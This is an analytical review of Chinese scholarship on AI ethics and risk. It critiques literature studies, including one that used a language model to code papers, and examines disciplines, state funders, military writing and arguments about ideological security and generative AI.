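A Chinese review of the same literature, Lu and Cui's *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China* (2022), was also critical, finding that domestic research on AI ethics was cut off from practice, unsystematic and out of date. Lu and Cui did not blame politics for these faults, and their remedy was an AI ethics "with Chinese characteristics" that followed both official policy and the latest technology.

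Zhu found that 166 articles proposed solutions, usually two or three each. The most common was structural reform (73), which included ethics committees, audits of algorithms, penalties and subsidies. New legislation came next (69), ahead of clearer definitions of values (64) and ethical principles (52). International cooperation came last (23).

Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars preferred binding law to voluntary principles. The gap between 69 and 52 is not large, and an author could propose both, but the penalties and audits under structural reform also support this conclusion. China later adopted binding rules, including the Personal Information Protection Law and rules on recommendation algorithms. Zhu leaves open whether the government was responding to scholars and citizens or was tightening its control over technology companies anyway.

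In the 110 articles that cited ethical guidelines, the most common were the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (43), and its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (40). Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics came third (37), ahead of the Chinese government's own principles (21).

Zhu takes these results as evidence that Chinese scholars mostly share the concerns of their international counterparts. The search term makes this conclusion more likely, because people who write about "AI ethics" have already adopted much of the international vocabulary. Zhu acknowledges that the search may have missed scholars who wrote about "governance" instead. Computer scientists are largely missing too, as only seven articles had an author from the hard sciences. Zhu also does not describe a second coder, so it is unclear how often another reader would have sorted the passages differently.

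### A language model compares China and the EU

Jiang aimed to extend this work to more years, more scientists and a second region. (The thesis gives Zhu's sample as 328 articles, which is the number of search results before screening.) For China, Jiang searched CNKI for articles on AI that also used either of two words for ethics and morality. This search was limited to journals in CSSCI and its natural-science counterpart, the Chinese Science Citation Database. For the EU, Jiang searched Web of Science. Both searches covered 2015 to 2024.

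Jiang drew up a list of 29 topics from earlier research: 13 ethical issues, 11 solutions and 5 kinds of participant, such as governments and companies. The program then gave the full text of each paper to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, with the question "Does the following paper discuss any of these topics?" The model had to answer yes or no for each topic, given only its Chinese or English name, without definitions or worked examples. Jiang calls the share of papers with a yes the topic's density.

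Human autonomy and privacy were prominent in both regions. Chinese authors wrote more about "security" and "uncontrollability", while EU authors wrote more about transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Misinformation received relatively little attention in either region. Both groups favoured moral standards and responsible use as solutions, but Chinese authors relied more on legislation and EU authors on human oversight and ethical product design.

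Jiang also compared 2015–2019 with 2020–2024. In the later period, Chinese authors discussed transparency, privacy and fairness more but used the term "human rights" less, which Jiang attributes to its political sensitivity. Zhu similarly found that scholars discussed the substance of freedom while avoiding the word. Chinese scientists also mentioned "severe harms" more often. EU scientists did not, and their attention to unemployment and uncontrollability declined.

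The list of topics limits what the thesis can show about the three framings of danger. It has no entry for ideology, national security or human extinction, so the thesis has no separate results for any of them. "Severe harms" covers physical and psychological injury as well as autonomous weapons, so an increase in that category does not necessarily mean more concern about catastrophe.

### Problems with labels and selection

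The contrast over "security" may come partly from translation. The English label was "Security", while the Chinese label was 安全性, a form of *anquan* that also covers safety. Suppose a Chinese paper and a German paper written in English both discuss crashes of self-driving cars. The Chinese paper fits 安全性, but the German paper would probably use the word "safety", and the model could reasonably classify it as not matching "Security".

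The thesis defines security broadly, to include system failures and harm to society, but the model never received that definition. The Chinese label, 安全性, can be even broader and could cover articles about politically unwelcome content, which the standard cited by China Media Project counts as an *anquan* risk. A fairer test would give the model the same written definition in both languages, or split the topic into accidents, attacks, and threats to the state.

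"Uncontrollability" translates more neatly, but it is an unusual word in English. European authors with the same concern may write about "human oversight", and Jiang found that they discussed oversight more than Chinese authors did. The two groups may differ more in whether they describe the problem or the remedy than in how much they worry about control. Jiang's definition also includes behaviour that people cannot predict or understand, and many ordinary algorithms behave that way.

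Jiang also selected the Chinese and European papers differently. The searches returned 2,339 Chinese papers and 879 from the EU. To reduce the imbalance, Jiang kept all the Chinese science papers but only the top 30% of social science papers by CNKI's relevance score in most years. Jiang applied no such ranking to the EU papers, which only had to be on topic and available free or through the university library.

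Most of the Chinese papers are therefore those that CNKI ranked as closest to the words "AI", "ethics" and "morality". A philosopher's essay on machine morality would probably rank well above an article on hospital software with a section on ethics. A similar hospital article could stay in the EU sample. This difference in selection could raise the Chinese figures for abstract subjects such as uncontrollability, even if the two regions had the same interests. Choosing 30% at random would have avoided the problem.

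The mix of disciplines also differs, since scientists wrote 55% of the EU papers but only 16% of the Chinese ones. Jiang found broadly similar patterns among scientists and social scientists within each region, so this difference probably matters less than the ranking.

Documents from outside academia suggest that Chinese institutions also pay attention to transparency, even if EU ethicists write more about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares papers from governments and companies, and finds that the Chinese ones describe the difficulty of explaining algorithms as an inherent problem of AI. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, refers to an "interpretability risk".

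### The accuracy check and the calibration rule

To check the model, Jiang divided the papers into eight blocks by region, discipline and period, and hand-coded ten random papers from each. The smallest block had only eight papers, which brought the total to 78. The blocks vary enormously in size:

| Group | Papers, 2015–2019 | Papers, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese social science | 137 | 568 |
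| Chinese science | 14 | 125 |
| EU social science | 8 | 263 |
| EU science | 15 | 312 |

The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's yeses that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jiang counted a score above 0.65 as good. The model scored above that threshold in 72.8% of the 232 combinations of topic and block, slightly more often for the EU (74.1%) than for China (71.6%).

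This standard is easy to meet when a topic is common. A model that answers yes for every paper, without using the text, has a recall of 1 because it never misses a case. If half of the papers discuss the topic, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, which meets the standard.

Jiang found that GPT-4o-mini too often marked papers as discussing a topic, probably because a passing mention was enough under the prompt. In one case, only 14% of the papers marked as discussing "public education" were marked correctly. Jiang dropped that topic from the analysis, along with algorithmic literacy and environmental harms. But the results were worst in the two Chinese blocks from 2020–2024, which contain 693 of the 844 Chinese papers.

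Jiang then tried to correct the remaining errors with a rule applied to each topic in each block. The rule counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, then multiplies that number by the share of the model's answers that were correct in the hand-checked papers. Results of at least 0.5 count as a yes and lower results as a no.

Suppose the model labels 300 papers in the block of 568 Chinese social science papers as discussing a topic. If its labels were correct for five of the ten checked papers, each yes becomes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and all 300 still count. If they were correct for four, each yes becomes 0.4, and none count. A single hand-checked paper can thus change the topic's density from 53% to zero. A no stays at 0 whatever the multiplier, so the rule can never restore a case that the model missed.

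A more useful correction would adjust the total:

estimated number of papers = yeses × precision / recall

If the model answers yes for 300 papers, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, the estimate is 200 papers, or 35% of the block. Jiang's rule would normally leave the figure at 300. The published densities therefore reflect the model's uncorrected answers, except where the rule has deleted a topic from a block entirely. Even the better formula would give only rough estimates from ten papers per block.

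Jiang acknowledges several of these weaknesses, warns that a second run of the model would not give identical results, and recommends more hand-coded papers, more annotators, a more precise prompt and a way to find topics that are not on the list. The much stronger models now available would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not fix the problems with the labels or the selection of papers.

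### Change over time and the appeal to culture

Comparing the two periods cannot show what changed after 2023. The later period begins almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it combines articles about facial recognition in 2020 with articles about chatbots in 2024, and an increase between the periods could have come from either. Jiang recorded the year of each paper but merged the years because some had few papers. Chinese social science has 568 papers in the later period, which should be enough to compare 2020–2022 with 2023–2024.

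Some groups also have very few papers from the earlier period. The finding that Chinese scientists increasingly discuss severe harms is based on comparing 14 early papers with 125 later ones, so one early paper changes the starting figure by seven percentage points. If five of the 14 mentioned severe harms, the rate would be 36%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 65%. Jiang's suggestion that scientists notice dangers sooner because they understand the technology is plausible, but the increase itself is uncertain. The apparent decline in European concern about uncontrollability is no more certain, because it starts from 23 papers.

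Jiang attributes many of the results to culture. In the thesis, Jiang argues that Chinese authors stress security because Confucianism values a safe and stable society, while Europeans stress fairness and transparency because of liberalism and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Jiang takes these ideas from earlier writing and does not test them. For example, Jiang does not check whether authors who cite Confucian ideas write more about security than authors who do not.

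The cultural explanation is also flexible. Jiang uses Confucian harmony to explain both why Chinese scholars put society before the individual and why they increasingly discuss individual rights. Song Bing, whom Zhu cites, argues that Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism make Chinese people less fearful of AI as a moral agent. If the same tradition can explain both more and less worry about AI, it does not help predict what scholars will write.

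There are simpler possible explanations. The state's emphasis on *anquan* gives scholars a reason to use the word whatever their philosophy, and many would naturally call for a general AI law while the country still lacked one. Jiang's data do not show which explanation is right either. Researchers could separate culture from politics by comparing mainland articles with Chinese-language ones from Taiwan, which shares much of the Confucian heritage but has a very different political system.

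Zhu and Jiang used different searches and methods, but both found that privacy and the relationship between people and machines were leading concerns in China, and that Chinese scholars often called for legislation. These are the safest conclusions from the two studies because they do not depend on the thesis alone. The evidence for a greater Chinese emphasis on security and uncontrollability comes only from the language model's answers.

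### Newer reviews and military writing

More recent reviews cover similar ground without counting topics. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), at Beijing Normal University's business school, sorted AI's ethical problems by what the system does: collecting data, classifying and predicting, producing work or giving advice, and keeping people company. The headings do not include state security or loss of control. The team begins its abstract by calling AI an engine of "new quality productive forces", an official slogan for growth through technology, and presents the review as a contribution to China's next five-year plan period.

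Chinese researchers have also begun to use language models to code articles from CNKI. In *The Evolution of Research Methods in the Digital Humanities Perspective*, Sun and Wang (2025) used the Chinese model GLM-4 to study research methods rather than AI risk, but the same approach would work for coding articles against a list of dangers.

The closest reading of articles about danger comes from research on the Chinese military. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from CNKI, dated 2020 to 2022, and took detailed notes on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using the technology. Officers and researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of those 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote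 16.

Many of the authors worried about AI systems that soldiers could not trust. They feared that such systems might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side, and that they would be less effective as weapons. These concerns overlap with international safety research because the harm comes from the system's own behaviour. But Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed problems, so the sample cannot show how common such worries are among Chinese military authors in general.

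Bresnick allowed for self-censorship, since criticising the PLA openly can damage an author's career. When an article recommended that China develop some capability, Bresnick treated this as a sign that the author thought it was lacking. The method would also suit civilian research. It picks up indirect criticism but risks counting routine suggestions as criticism.

Later military studies cover the period after ChatGPT. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), writing for RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They studied the direction and difficulties of the PLA's modernisation, so risk was only part of their subject. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, draws on more than 145,000 articles from the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. The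 newspaper is an official military publication, so its articles are better evidence of what the leadership wants soldiers to read than of what scholars think.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, drew on official, military and academic texts. They found an active debate with three recurring principles: that ethics should follow from each state's sovereignty rather than from universal rules, that humans must keep control under the party's leadership, and that China should stay ambiguous enough to cooperate abroad while protecting its own security. The second principle complicates any count of articles about control, because "human control" can have different meanings. A Chinese military author may mean that the party must stay in command, while a Western safety researcher may mean only that some person must be able to stop the machine.

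## Disciplines, institutions and funders

Military officers write about weapon failures because they work with weapons, and civilian scholars' jobs probably also shape their concerns. Law professors look for gaps in the law and lecturers in Marxism for threats to Marxism. Records of authors and grants show which disciplines write about AI and, less clearly, who funds the work.

### The disciplines behind the articles

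Most Chinese-language writing on AI and society comes from the social sciences and philosophy. The CSSCI articles that Zhu and Chu mapped approach AI mainly from philosophy, management, education and law. By contrast, *人文社科领域人工智能研究论文及基金项目分析* ("AI Papers and Funded Projects in the Humanities and Social Sciences"; Wuhan University Library, 2021) found 6,188 CSSCI articles on AI from 2017 to September 2021, mostly in education, library and information science, and general social science. The last category consists of multidisciplinary journals, where philosophers and lawyers also publish, so the two results may differ less than they appear to.

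Neither count could have found many natural scientists, because CSSCI leaves out their journals. The same limit affects Zhu's sample of AI ethics articles, in which only 7 of 262 had an author from the hard sciences. Jiang also searched science journals, but still found only 158 science papers, compared with 2,181 social science papers. Scientists thus wrote about 7% of the Chinese results, compared with 51% for the EU (444 of 879).

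That gap exaggerates the difference in interest. Jiang's EU papers were all in English, the language in which European scientists normally publish. The Chinese papers were all in Chinese, which many of China's computer scientists use for only part of their work, so the 7% reflects their choice of language as well as subject.

It is harder to establish whether discipline affects what authors fear. Zhu found no significant difference between the concerns of male and female authors and suspected that discipline mattered more than gender, but seven articles were too few to test this.

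Jiang's sample included more scientists, and it showed that disciplines differed more in the solutions they proposed than in the risks they worried about. Chinese scientists wrote more about technical solutions and international cooperation, while social scientists wrote more about the general public. Jiang thinks scientists want cooperation because foreign restrictions on technology, such as American limits on chip exports, affect them directly. These findings depend on the language model's answers, which are prone to error. Jiang also treats social science as a single group, so the results can't show whether Marxists and economists differ.

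### Universities and committees

Zhu's sample includes authors from 198 institutions, only nine of them private. Every province-level region had at least one of these institutions, but eastern China produced 63% of the articles. No single university dominates the subject. Tsinghua University produced the most articles, 15, which is less than 6% of the total. East China Normal University followed with 11, and Peking University, Beijing Normal University and Shanghai University had 9 each.

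Influence on policy is more concentrated. Zhu notes that prominent scholars hold the most important positions on China's AI ethics committees, and names five. One is Xue Lan, who chaired the national expert committee that drafted the government's 2019 principles for responsible AI. Three of the others (Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Chen Xiaoping) are computer scientists. Scientists therefore probably have much more influence on official principles than their small share of the journal articles suggests.

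Chen's work also shows that counts by discipline can easily go wrong. The Wuhan librarians list an article by Chen on the goals of AI ethics that appeared in *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究), a leading philosophy journal. A count by journal would classify it as philosophy.

Even the prominent scholars have limited power. Jiang cites earlier work by Qiao-Franco and Zhu, who found that academics advise the government through informal contacts and official procedures but have no say in the final decision. The government can also influence who takes part in the discussion. Qiao-Franco and Zhu add that companies and academics keep participating partly because doing so gives them access to state resources.

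### Marxism, law and international relations

Schools of Marxism, which teach the compulsory political courses at Chinese universities and research party theory, are also the leading producers of work on online ideology. Hong and Zhai, who work at one of these schools, found 1,031 articles on the subject published in core journals between 1999 and July 2023. The most productive institutions were the schools of Marxism at Yanshan University (12 articles) and Dalian University of Technology (10), along with the Academy of Marxism at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute (10).

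These three account for only 3% of the articles, and only 28 authors wrote three or more. Hong and Zhai complain that universities rarely collaborate on the subject and that ties between the humanities and engineering are weak. If they are right, many of the people writing about AI as a threat to official values have little regular contact with the people who build it.

AI became a prominent part of this literature only recently. Hong and Zhai report that "artificial intelligence" and "risk prevention" became burst keywords after 2020, and that articles on AI and the risks of online ideology then increased rapidly. Their data end in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, so much of that increase probably came before the release.

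An author's affiliation with a school of Marxism is still a poor guide to how they frame AI risk, because Marxist scholarship on AI covers more than ideological security. The Wuhan librarians selected 35 notable Chinese articles from 2020 and 2021 by citations and journal quality. One examines AI through Marx's labour theory of value, and another asks whether AI causes a "new alienation" of human beings. Four of the 35 titles concern jobs or wages, and none mentions ideological security.

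Law faculties have a more direct route to policy because they can draft the statutes they want. *AI Safety in China #21*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how several scholars published "model laws" after an official announcement about legislative plans. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a group at Nanjing University Law School became the third to publish a draft, after groups at CASS and the China University of Political Science and Law. The Nanjing draft is a short statement of principles to which regulators could attach more specific rules.

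After the wording of the legislative plans changed, Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of one of the draft AI laws, argued in essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the legislative approach was evolving and that lawmakers could also deal with AI by revising existing laws, such as the one on road traffic safety. Outsiders could have read the change as a sign that the government had lost interest in an AI law, but Zhang disagreed.

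Legal training probably leads scholars to write more about biased algorithms than about human extinction, because a lawsuit needs a victim and a defendant. The two plainly legal articles on the Wuhan list fit this expectation, as they deal with discrimination by AI and the use of AI in criminal justice. But someone drafting a general AI law has to consider every kind of harm, so the draft laws may cover more dangers than the articles do.

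Scholars of international relations tend to connect AI with rivalry between states. For example, AI Safety in China reported that the Tongji University scholar called existential risk a national security issue. Another article on the Wuhan list studies American AI development and the US government's strategy. International relations is not among the leading disciplines in any of the counts above, but its scholars appear often in English-language accounts of Chinese opinion. They write about China's dealings with other countries, which is what foreign analysts usually look for.

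### How the two state funds choose projects

Much of the money for academic research comes from two state funds. The National Social Science Fund of China (NSSFC) supports the social sciences and humanities, and its office is part of the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) supports the natural sciences, engineering and management. Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) describes the NSFC as the country's main funder of basic research.

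The National Social Science Fund of China (NSSFC) and the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) both steer some of their money toward chosen topics and leave researchers more freedom with the rest. The NSSFC publishes a list of topics for its "major projects", and teams of scholars compete for them. For an NSFC "general project", researchers propose their own topic and other academics review the proposal.

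The directed calls give some idea of the state's priorities. 科学网's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026) ("NSFC Releases Eight Project Guides") reports that the NSFC issued eight of them on 30 September 2026. One was for a major programme under a joint AI fund with Shenzhen, and another invited young researchers to combine AI with energy science. The other subjects ranged from neutrinos to the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). None of the eight titles mentioned AI safety or risk.

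Titles are weak evidence, however, because applicants have to log in to the NSFC's grant system to see the details of a call. The NSFC did the same in June 2026 for its first major projects under the new five-year plan (Sina Finance, *国家自然科学基金“十五五”第一批重大项目指南发布*, 2026). A call with "artificial intelligence" in its title could include a project on loss of control without outsiders knowing.

For the NSSFC, the Wuhan librarians counted 232 projects related to AI between 2017 and 2021:

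| Type of project | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 16 | 7% |
| Key | 14 | 6% |
| General | 144 | 62% |
| Young scholars | 58 | 25% |

The count leaves out the major projects for 2021, which the fund had not yet announced. The leading disciplines were management, law, journalism and communication, and philosophy. Education, though prominent among the articles, was not one of them, perhaps because the NSSFC runs its education grants through a separate programme.

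Apart from "artificial intelligence", the most common words in the project list included "development", "innovation", "mechanism" and "deep learning". None of these words refers to a danger, but a project described with them could still be about harm, such as one on the "mechanism" of algorithmic discrimination.

Grants do not appear to have started the boom in articles. The librarians found that Chinese publications grew quickly after the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, while the number of NSSFC projects rose steadily and did not jump until 2020. The totals also suggest this, since the 232 projects would have had to produce about 27 articles each to account for all 6,188. Most authors probably had another funder, an NSSFC grant on a different subject, or no grant at all.

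The Wuhan count ends more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it provides a baseline for the NSSFC but doesn't show what changed after 2023. Researchers could repeat the search on later project lists and compare the share of AI projects that concern a particular danger.

### State money for technical safety research

The clearest change in funding around 2023 concerns technical research. Concordia AI argued that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, either through NSFC grants or through government plans and pilot schemes. An article in Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported this view and also mentioned a new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI, which the government had announced in December, apparently of 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #7* likewise reported government funding for safety and alignment research, provided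 by the NSFC.

A dedicated programme matters because it signals to computer scientists that alignment is a respectable subject for a grant application. But Sixth Tone cautioned that it was too early to tell whether the programme marked a real shift. Some experts have proposed that a third of all AI research funding should go to safety, and a single funding call falls far short of that.

Almost three years later, outsiders still lacked a good figure for total spending. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered safety funding in its brief of 15 October 2026. Five days later, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) noted that most research groups were at universities and that nobody had figures for safety-specific funding. General donation figures did not show how much reached independent researchers. Concordia AI's count of papers on the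 safety of the most advanced systems rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026.

An increase in safety papers does not necessarily mean an increase in safety funding, because a professor can study alignment with an ordinary NSFC grant for machine learning, or with a university salary and borrowed computing time. The state may also have funded safety through larger programmes. In June 2026, the office of a national science and technology project on AI issued its first public call for proposals, and a count of dedicated safety grants would not include any safety research that the project supports.

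A search for every grant on AI *anquan* would instead overcount, because it would include research on hacking, data leaks and content filtering. Someone would have to read the project descriptions to produce a useful estimate.

### The funding notes of three articles

Chinese journals usually print a funding note on an article's first page. The note lists the funder, the project number and often the project's title, so a researcher could in principle match thousands of articles to their funders. Three articles show what can be learned from these notes and where they are misleading.

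Hong and Zhai's study of online ideology is the most straightforward case, because the funder, the school of Marxism and the ideological subject are consistent with one another. Its note lists an NSSFC major project, number 23&ZD004, on the "scientific system and original contributions" of Xi Jinping's thought on culture. In the project number, "23" stands for 2023 and "ZD" for *zhongda* ("major").

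The second article comes from public administration. In *人工智能公众风险感知的类型与演化* ("Types and Evolution of Public Perceptions of AI Risk"), Li and Li (2024) analysed 4.3 million social media posts from around the world. They sorted people's worries into six groups, none of which concerns ideology: transparency, control of new technology, ethics, automated decisions, jobs and privacy.

Li and Li then examined what influences public worry and concluded that trust in government reduces it, although the effect in their model is tiny. They argue that greater trust would make society more stable and help the public accept AI regulation. They come close to the social stability framing by treating public anxiety itself as something for the government to manage.

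The funding note lists two NSFC general projects and an award from Shanghai's education authorities. The first digit of both NSFC numbers (71974057 and 72374132) identifies the management department, and the next two give the year. One grant dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the other from 2023. The note doesn't give the projects' titles, so it is unclear whether either was originally about AI.

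Zhu and Chu's study is the exception. It is a general survey of AI research, but they acknowledge a grant from Anhui province for research on "cognitive media warfare", which suggests propaganda and national security. Inferring the article's framing from the grant would therefore misclassify it.

| Article | Authors' field | Funder | Subject of the grant | Subject of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
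| Hong and Zhai | Marxism | NSSFC (major project) | Xi Jinping's thought on culture | Online ideology |
| Li and Li | Public affairs (first author) | NSFC (two general projects) and Shanghai | Not stated | Public worry about AI |
| Zhu and Chu | Philosophy of science | Anhui province | "Cognitive media warfare" | Trends in AI research |

The first two rows are consistent with the NSSFC supporting work on ideology and the NSFC supporting work on public management. However, three articles, none chosen at random, can only illustrate such a link and cannot show how common it is.

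### Why funders and framings might go together

If a larger sample did show a link, one explanation would be that funders steer authors. The NSSFC is well placed to do so because it belongs to the propaganda system and chooses the topics of its major projects. It can also act quickly. The party introduced the term "Xi Jinping Thought on Culture" in October 2023, and one of the fund's major projects on it has a 2023 project number.

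However, Hong and Zhai collected the articles for their study in July 2023, three months before the party introduced the doctrine that their grant is about. They had evidently begun the study before a project on that doctrine could exist, so the grant did not give them the idea, though it may have affected how they finished the work.

The NSSFC's project list is also hard to explain by steering alone. Major projects made up only 7% of its AI grants before 2022. Most of the rest were smaller awards, for which scholars have more freedom to propose their own subjects, though they may still choose subjects they think reviewers want.

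Alternatively, authors may choose the funders. A scholar who already studies online ideology will look for a grant that covers it, and may then list that grant on any article that roughly fits, because funders expect publications from the projects they support. This would explain the mismatch in Zhu and Chu's case, and why Li and Li listed a 2019 grant on a 2024 article.

The simplest explanation is that a researcher's discipline determines both the funder and the framing. A lecturer in Marxism normally applies to the NSSFC and writes about ideology, while a computer scientist applies to the NSFC and writes about algorithms. The funders would then appear to favour different risks even if they had no preference.

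An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose schools of Marxism publish 100 articles on AI, of which 80 are about ideology and 90 have NSSFC funding. Management schools also publish 100, of which 10 are about ideology and 20 have NSSFC funding. Suppose also that, within each discipline, funded and unfunded authors are equally likely to write about ideology:

- With NSSFC funding: (90 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.1) = 74 of 110 articles are about ideology, or 67%.
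- Without it: (10 × 0.8) + (80 × 0.1) = 16 of 90 articles are about ideology, or 18%.

The difference is almost fifty percentage points, although the funder influenced no one. A researcher who compared funding notes with keywords but ignored authors' departments could easily mistake this difference for the funder's influence.

Discipline probably explains most of the pattern in the limited evidence available, but politics still has an influence. The party decides that universities must teach Marxism. Hong and Zhai write that research on online ideology mainly follows the state's major policies, and they trace its growth to party congresses and Xi's speeches. A speech can change both what scholars write about and what the NSSFC funds, without the funding causing the change in scholarship.

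Scholars without grants feel political pressure too. Zhu quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, who wrote in an article that was later censored that neither the public nor the government much welcomes intellectuals who criticise social problems. Such pressure could keep an author away from a subject regardless of who funds the work.

Management is the best field for separating the explanations, because it is a leading discipline in the NSSFC's AI projects and also has its own department at the NSFC. Researchers could compare articles by management scholars funded by each. If those with NSSFC grants wrote much more about ideology or social stability than those with NSFC grants, discipline could not fully explain the difference. Checking what the same scholars published before their grants would then help show whether the funding changed their interests or went to scholars who already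 had them.

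## Arguments about ideological security and social stability

Readers can judge arguments about ideology and public order separately from the scholars' motives for making them. Most articles on AI and ideology make the same argument, and some of its steps have much better evidence than others. Writing on social stability varies more. Some authors worry about rumours, some about unemployment and some about foreign propaganda.

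### The ideological argument

One of the fullest versions is by Yang Xiaotong (2025), a philosopher at Zhejiang University, in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* ("The Ideological Metaphors of Generative AI and Responses to Their Risks"). Put simply, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Language models learn mostly from foreign text, especially English.
2. This text carries foreign values, which the models reproduce.
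3. Users trust the answers because they are fluent and seem neutral.
4. Official values therefore lose influence.
5. The party must therefore guide the development and use of AI.

In *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径* ("Risks in Spreading Mainstream Ideology in the Age of AI"), Wang and Yuan (2025), who work at a branch of the Henan party school, develop one part of this argument, the loss of influence. They warn of five failures, whose Chinese names all begin with 失 ("to lose"): silence, distortion, loss, discredit and ineffectiveness. They propose an "intelligent defence line" that rests on party leadership and also includes official values, control of the technology and better regulation.

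Kong and Hou (2024) cover a wider range of risks in *生成式人工智能的意识形态治理* ("Ideological Governance of Generative AI"), which discusses ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They argue that biased algorithms make ideology harder to supervise, that privacy leaks threaten ideological security, and that manipulation of public opinion weakens the official message. They also fear that people without access to the technology will have less of a voice, and that the pursuit of profit will distort how the state manages ideology.

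*文生视频模型的意识形态风险及其防范化解之策* ("Ideological Risks of Text-to-Video Models") describes the risks that AI-generated video poses to political direction, values and the guidance of public opinion. Yang Xiaotong writes, for example, that capitalists could fake footage of historic strikes, and Western countries could fake footage of a benign colonial past, until people remembered events that never happened.

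### Which steps have evidence

To support the claim about training data, Yang Xiaotong cites a white paper from Alibaba's research institute that puts English at 59.8% of the text on the internet and Chinese at only 1.3%. But these figures describe the internet, not any particular model's training data, and developers can choose a different mix. Language is also a rough guide to values, since English text includes Indian newspapers and Chinese state media.

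Chinese developers may still struggle to find enough Chinese text. In *国家安全视角下的人工智能风险与治理* ("AI Risks and Governance from the Perspective of National Security"), Yang Xiaoguang and Chen Kaihua (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university, note that the American web archive Common Crawl grows by about 386 terabytes a month. That is more than the total size of most open Chinese datasets.

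There is also evidence that models have political leanings. Yang and Chen cite a commentary from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, on political bias in ChatGPT. They also cite a study from the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most left-wing of the models tested and Meta's LLaMA the most right-wing. Li Siyu (2026), of the Liaoning party school, relies on the same two sources in *生成式人工智能可能引发的舆论风险及防范对策* ("Public Opinion Risks of Generative AI and Countermeasures").

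These findings support the idea that models are not neutral, but they fit the rest of the argument poorly. They concern the left-right divide and place two American models at opposite ends of it, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that American models spread a single Western ideology.

*生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The Impact of Generative AI on International Security"; Jia and Wang, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Zeng Qinghuai and Mao Weizhun on how ChatGPT portrays American foreign policy. Zeng and Mao collected 173 foreign policy actions by the American government between 1950 and 2024, including sanctions, military interventions and vetoes at the UN Security Council. They gave ChatGPT an outline of each action, asked it to summarise the events and explain the motives, and compared the emotional tone of its answers with that of factual accounts. ChatGPT's answers made American actions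 seem more justified and America's opponents seem worse.

This is the best evidence for the claim about foreign values, but the test does not rule out that ChatGPT gives a sympathetic answer when asked to explain any government's motives. Running the same test on Chinese and Russian actions, and on a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, would show whether ChatGPT favours the United States in particular.

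The claim that users trust the answers has much less support. Yang Xiaotong argues that chatbots create an emotional bond with users, that people let chatbots do their thinking ("cognitive outsourcing"), and that the answers look objective because the algorithms' workings are hidden. This is plausible, but Yang supports it with Marx, Marcuse and other theorists, and cites no study of how people use chatbots.

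Yang offers no measurement showing that official values have lost influence. When these articles appeared, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so users there needed a workaround to reach it, and domestic services had to follow the content rules of 2023. Hong and Zhai also quote an optimistic official assessment, Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 party congress, which described a "fundamental" turn for the better in ideology. An improving situation can still contain new dangers, but the claim that chatbots are eroding official values requires evidence that people's views have changed.

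### Foreign values or private profit

The conclusion that the party must guide AI is a political judgement that does not follow from the earlier steps alone. A reader could accept all of them and instead call for more Chinese-language data, better media education or a wider choice of models. Liu Weibing (2024), of Fudan University's school of Marxism, tries to fill this gap in *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范* ("How Ideological Risks Arise in the Age of AI and How to Prevent Them").

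Liu attributes the danger mainly to private profit. In Liu's account, companies select data and design algorithms to make money, and engineers do what their employers want. Recommendation systems then show people whatever keeps their attention, which leaves less room for official views. The platforms Liu cites are Chinese, including Weibo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and Liu gives Western infiltration only a small role. The remedy is therefore to restrain capital, which Liu argues only the party is strong enough to do.

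This version of the argument would hold even if every model were trained entirely on Chinese text. It has a different weakness, because it assumes that the party has no interests of its own that could distort a model's output. Liu supports this by citing the party's "purity" and "advanced nature", which are official doctrine and would not persuade anyone who doubted the assumption.

Yang Xiaotong combines both versions. Yang sees domestic models such as DeepSeek as an opportunity, but one that still carries risk because they use the same language technology as ChatGPT. Yang also borrows from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who wants users and workers to have a say in how technology is designed. Yet Yang would make official ideology the "core" standard for selecting training data, so people could help design a model but could not choose its values.

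### AI as a tool for spreading official values

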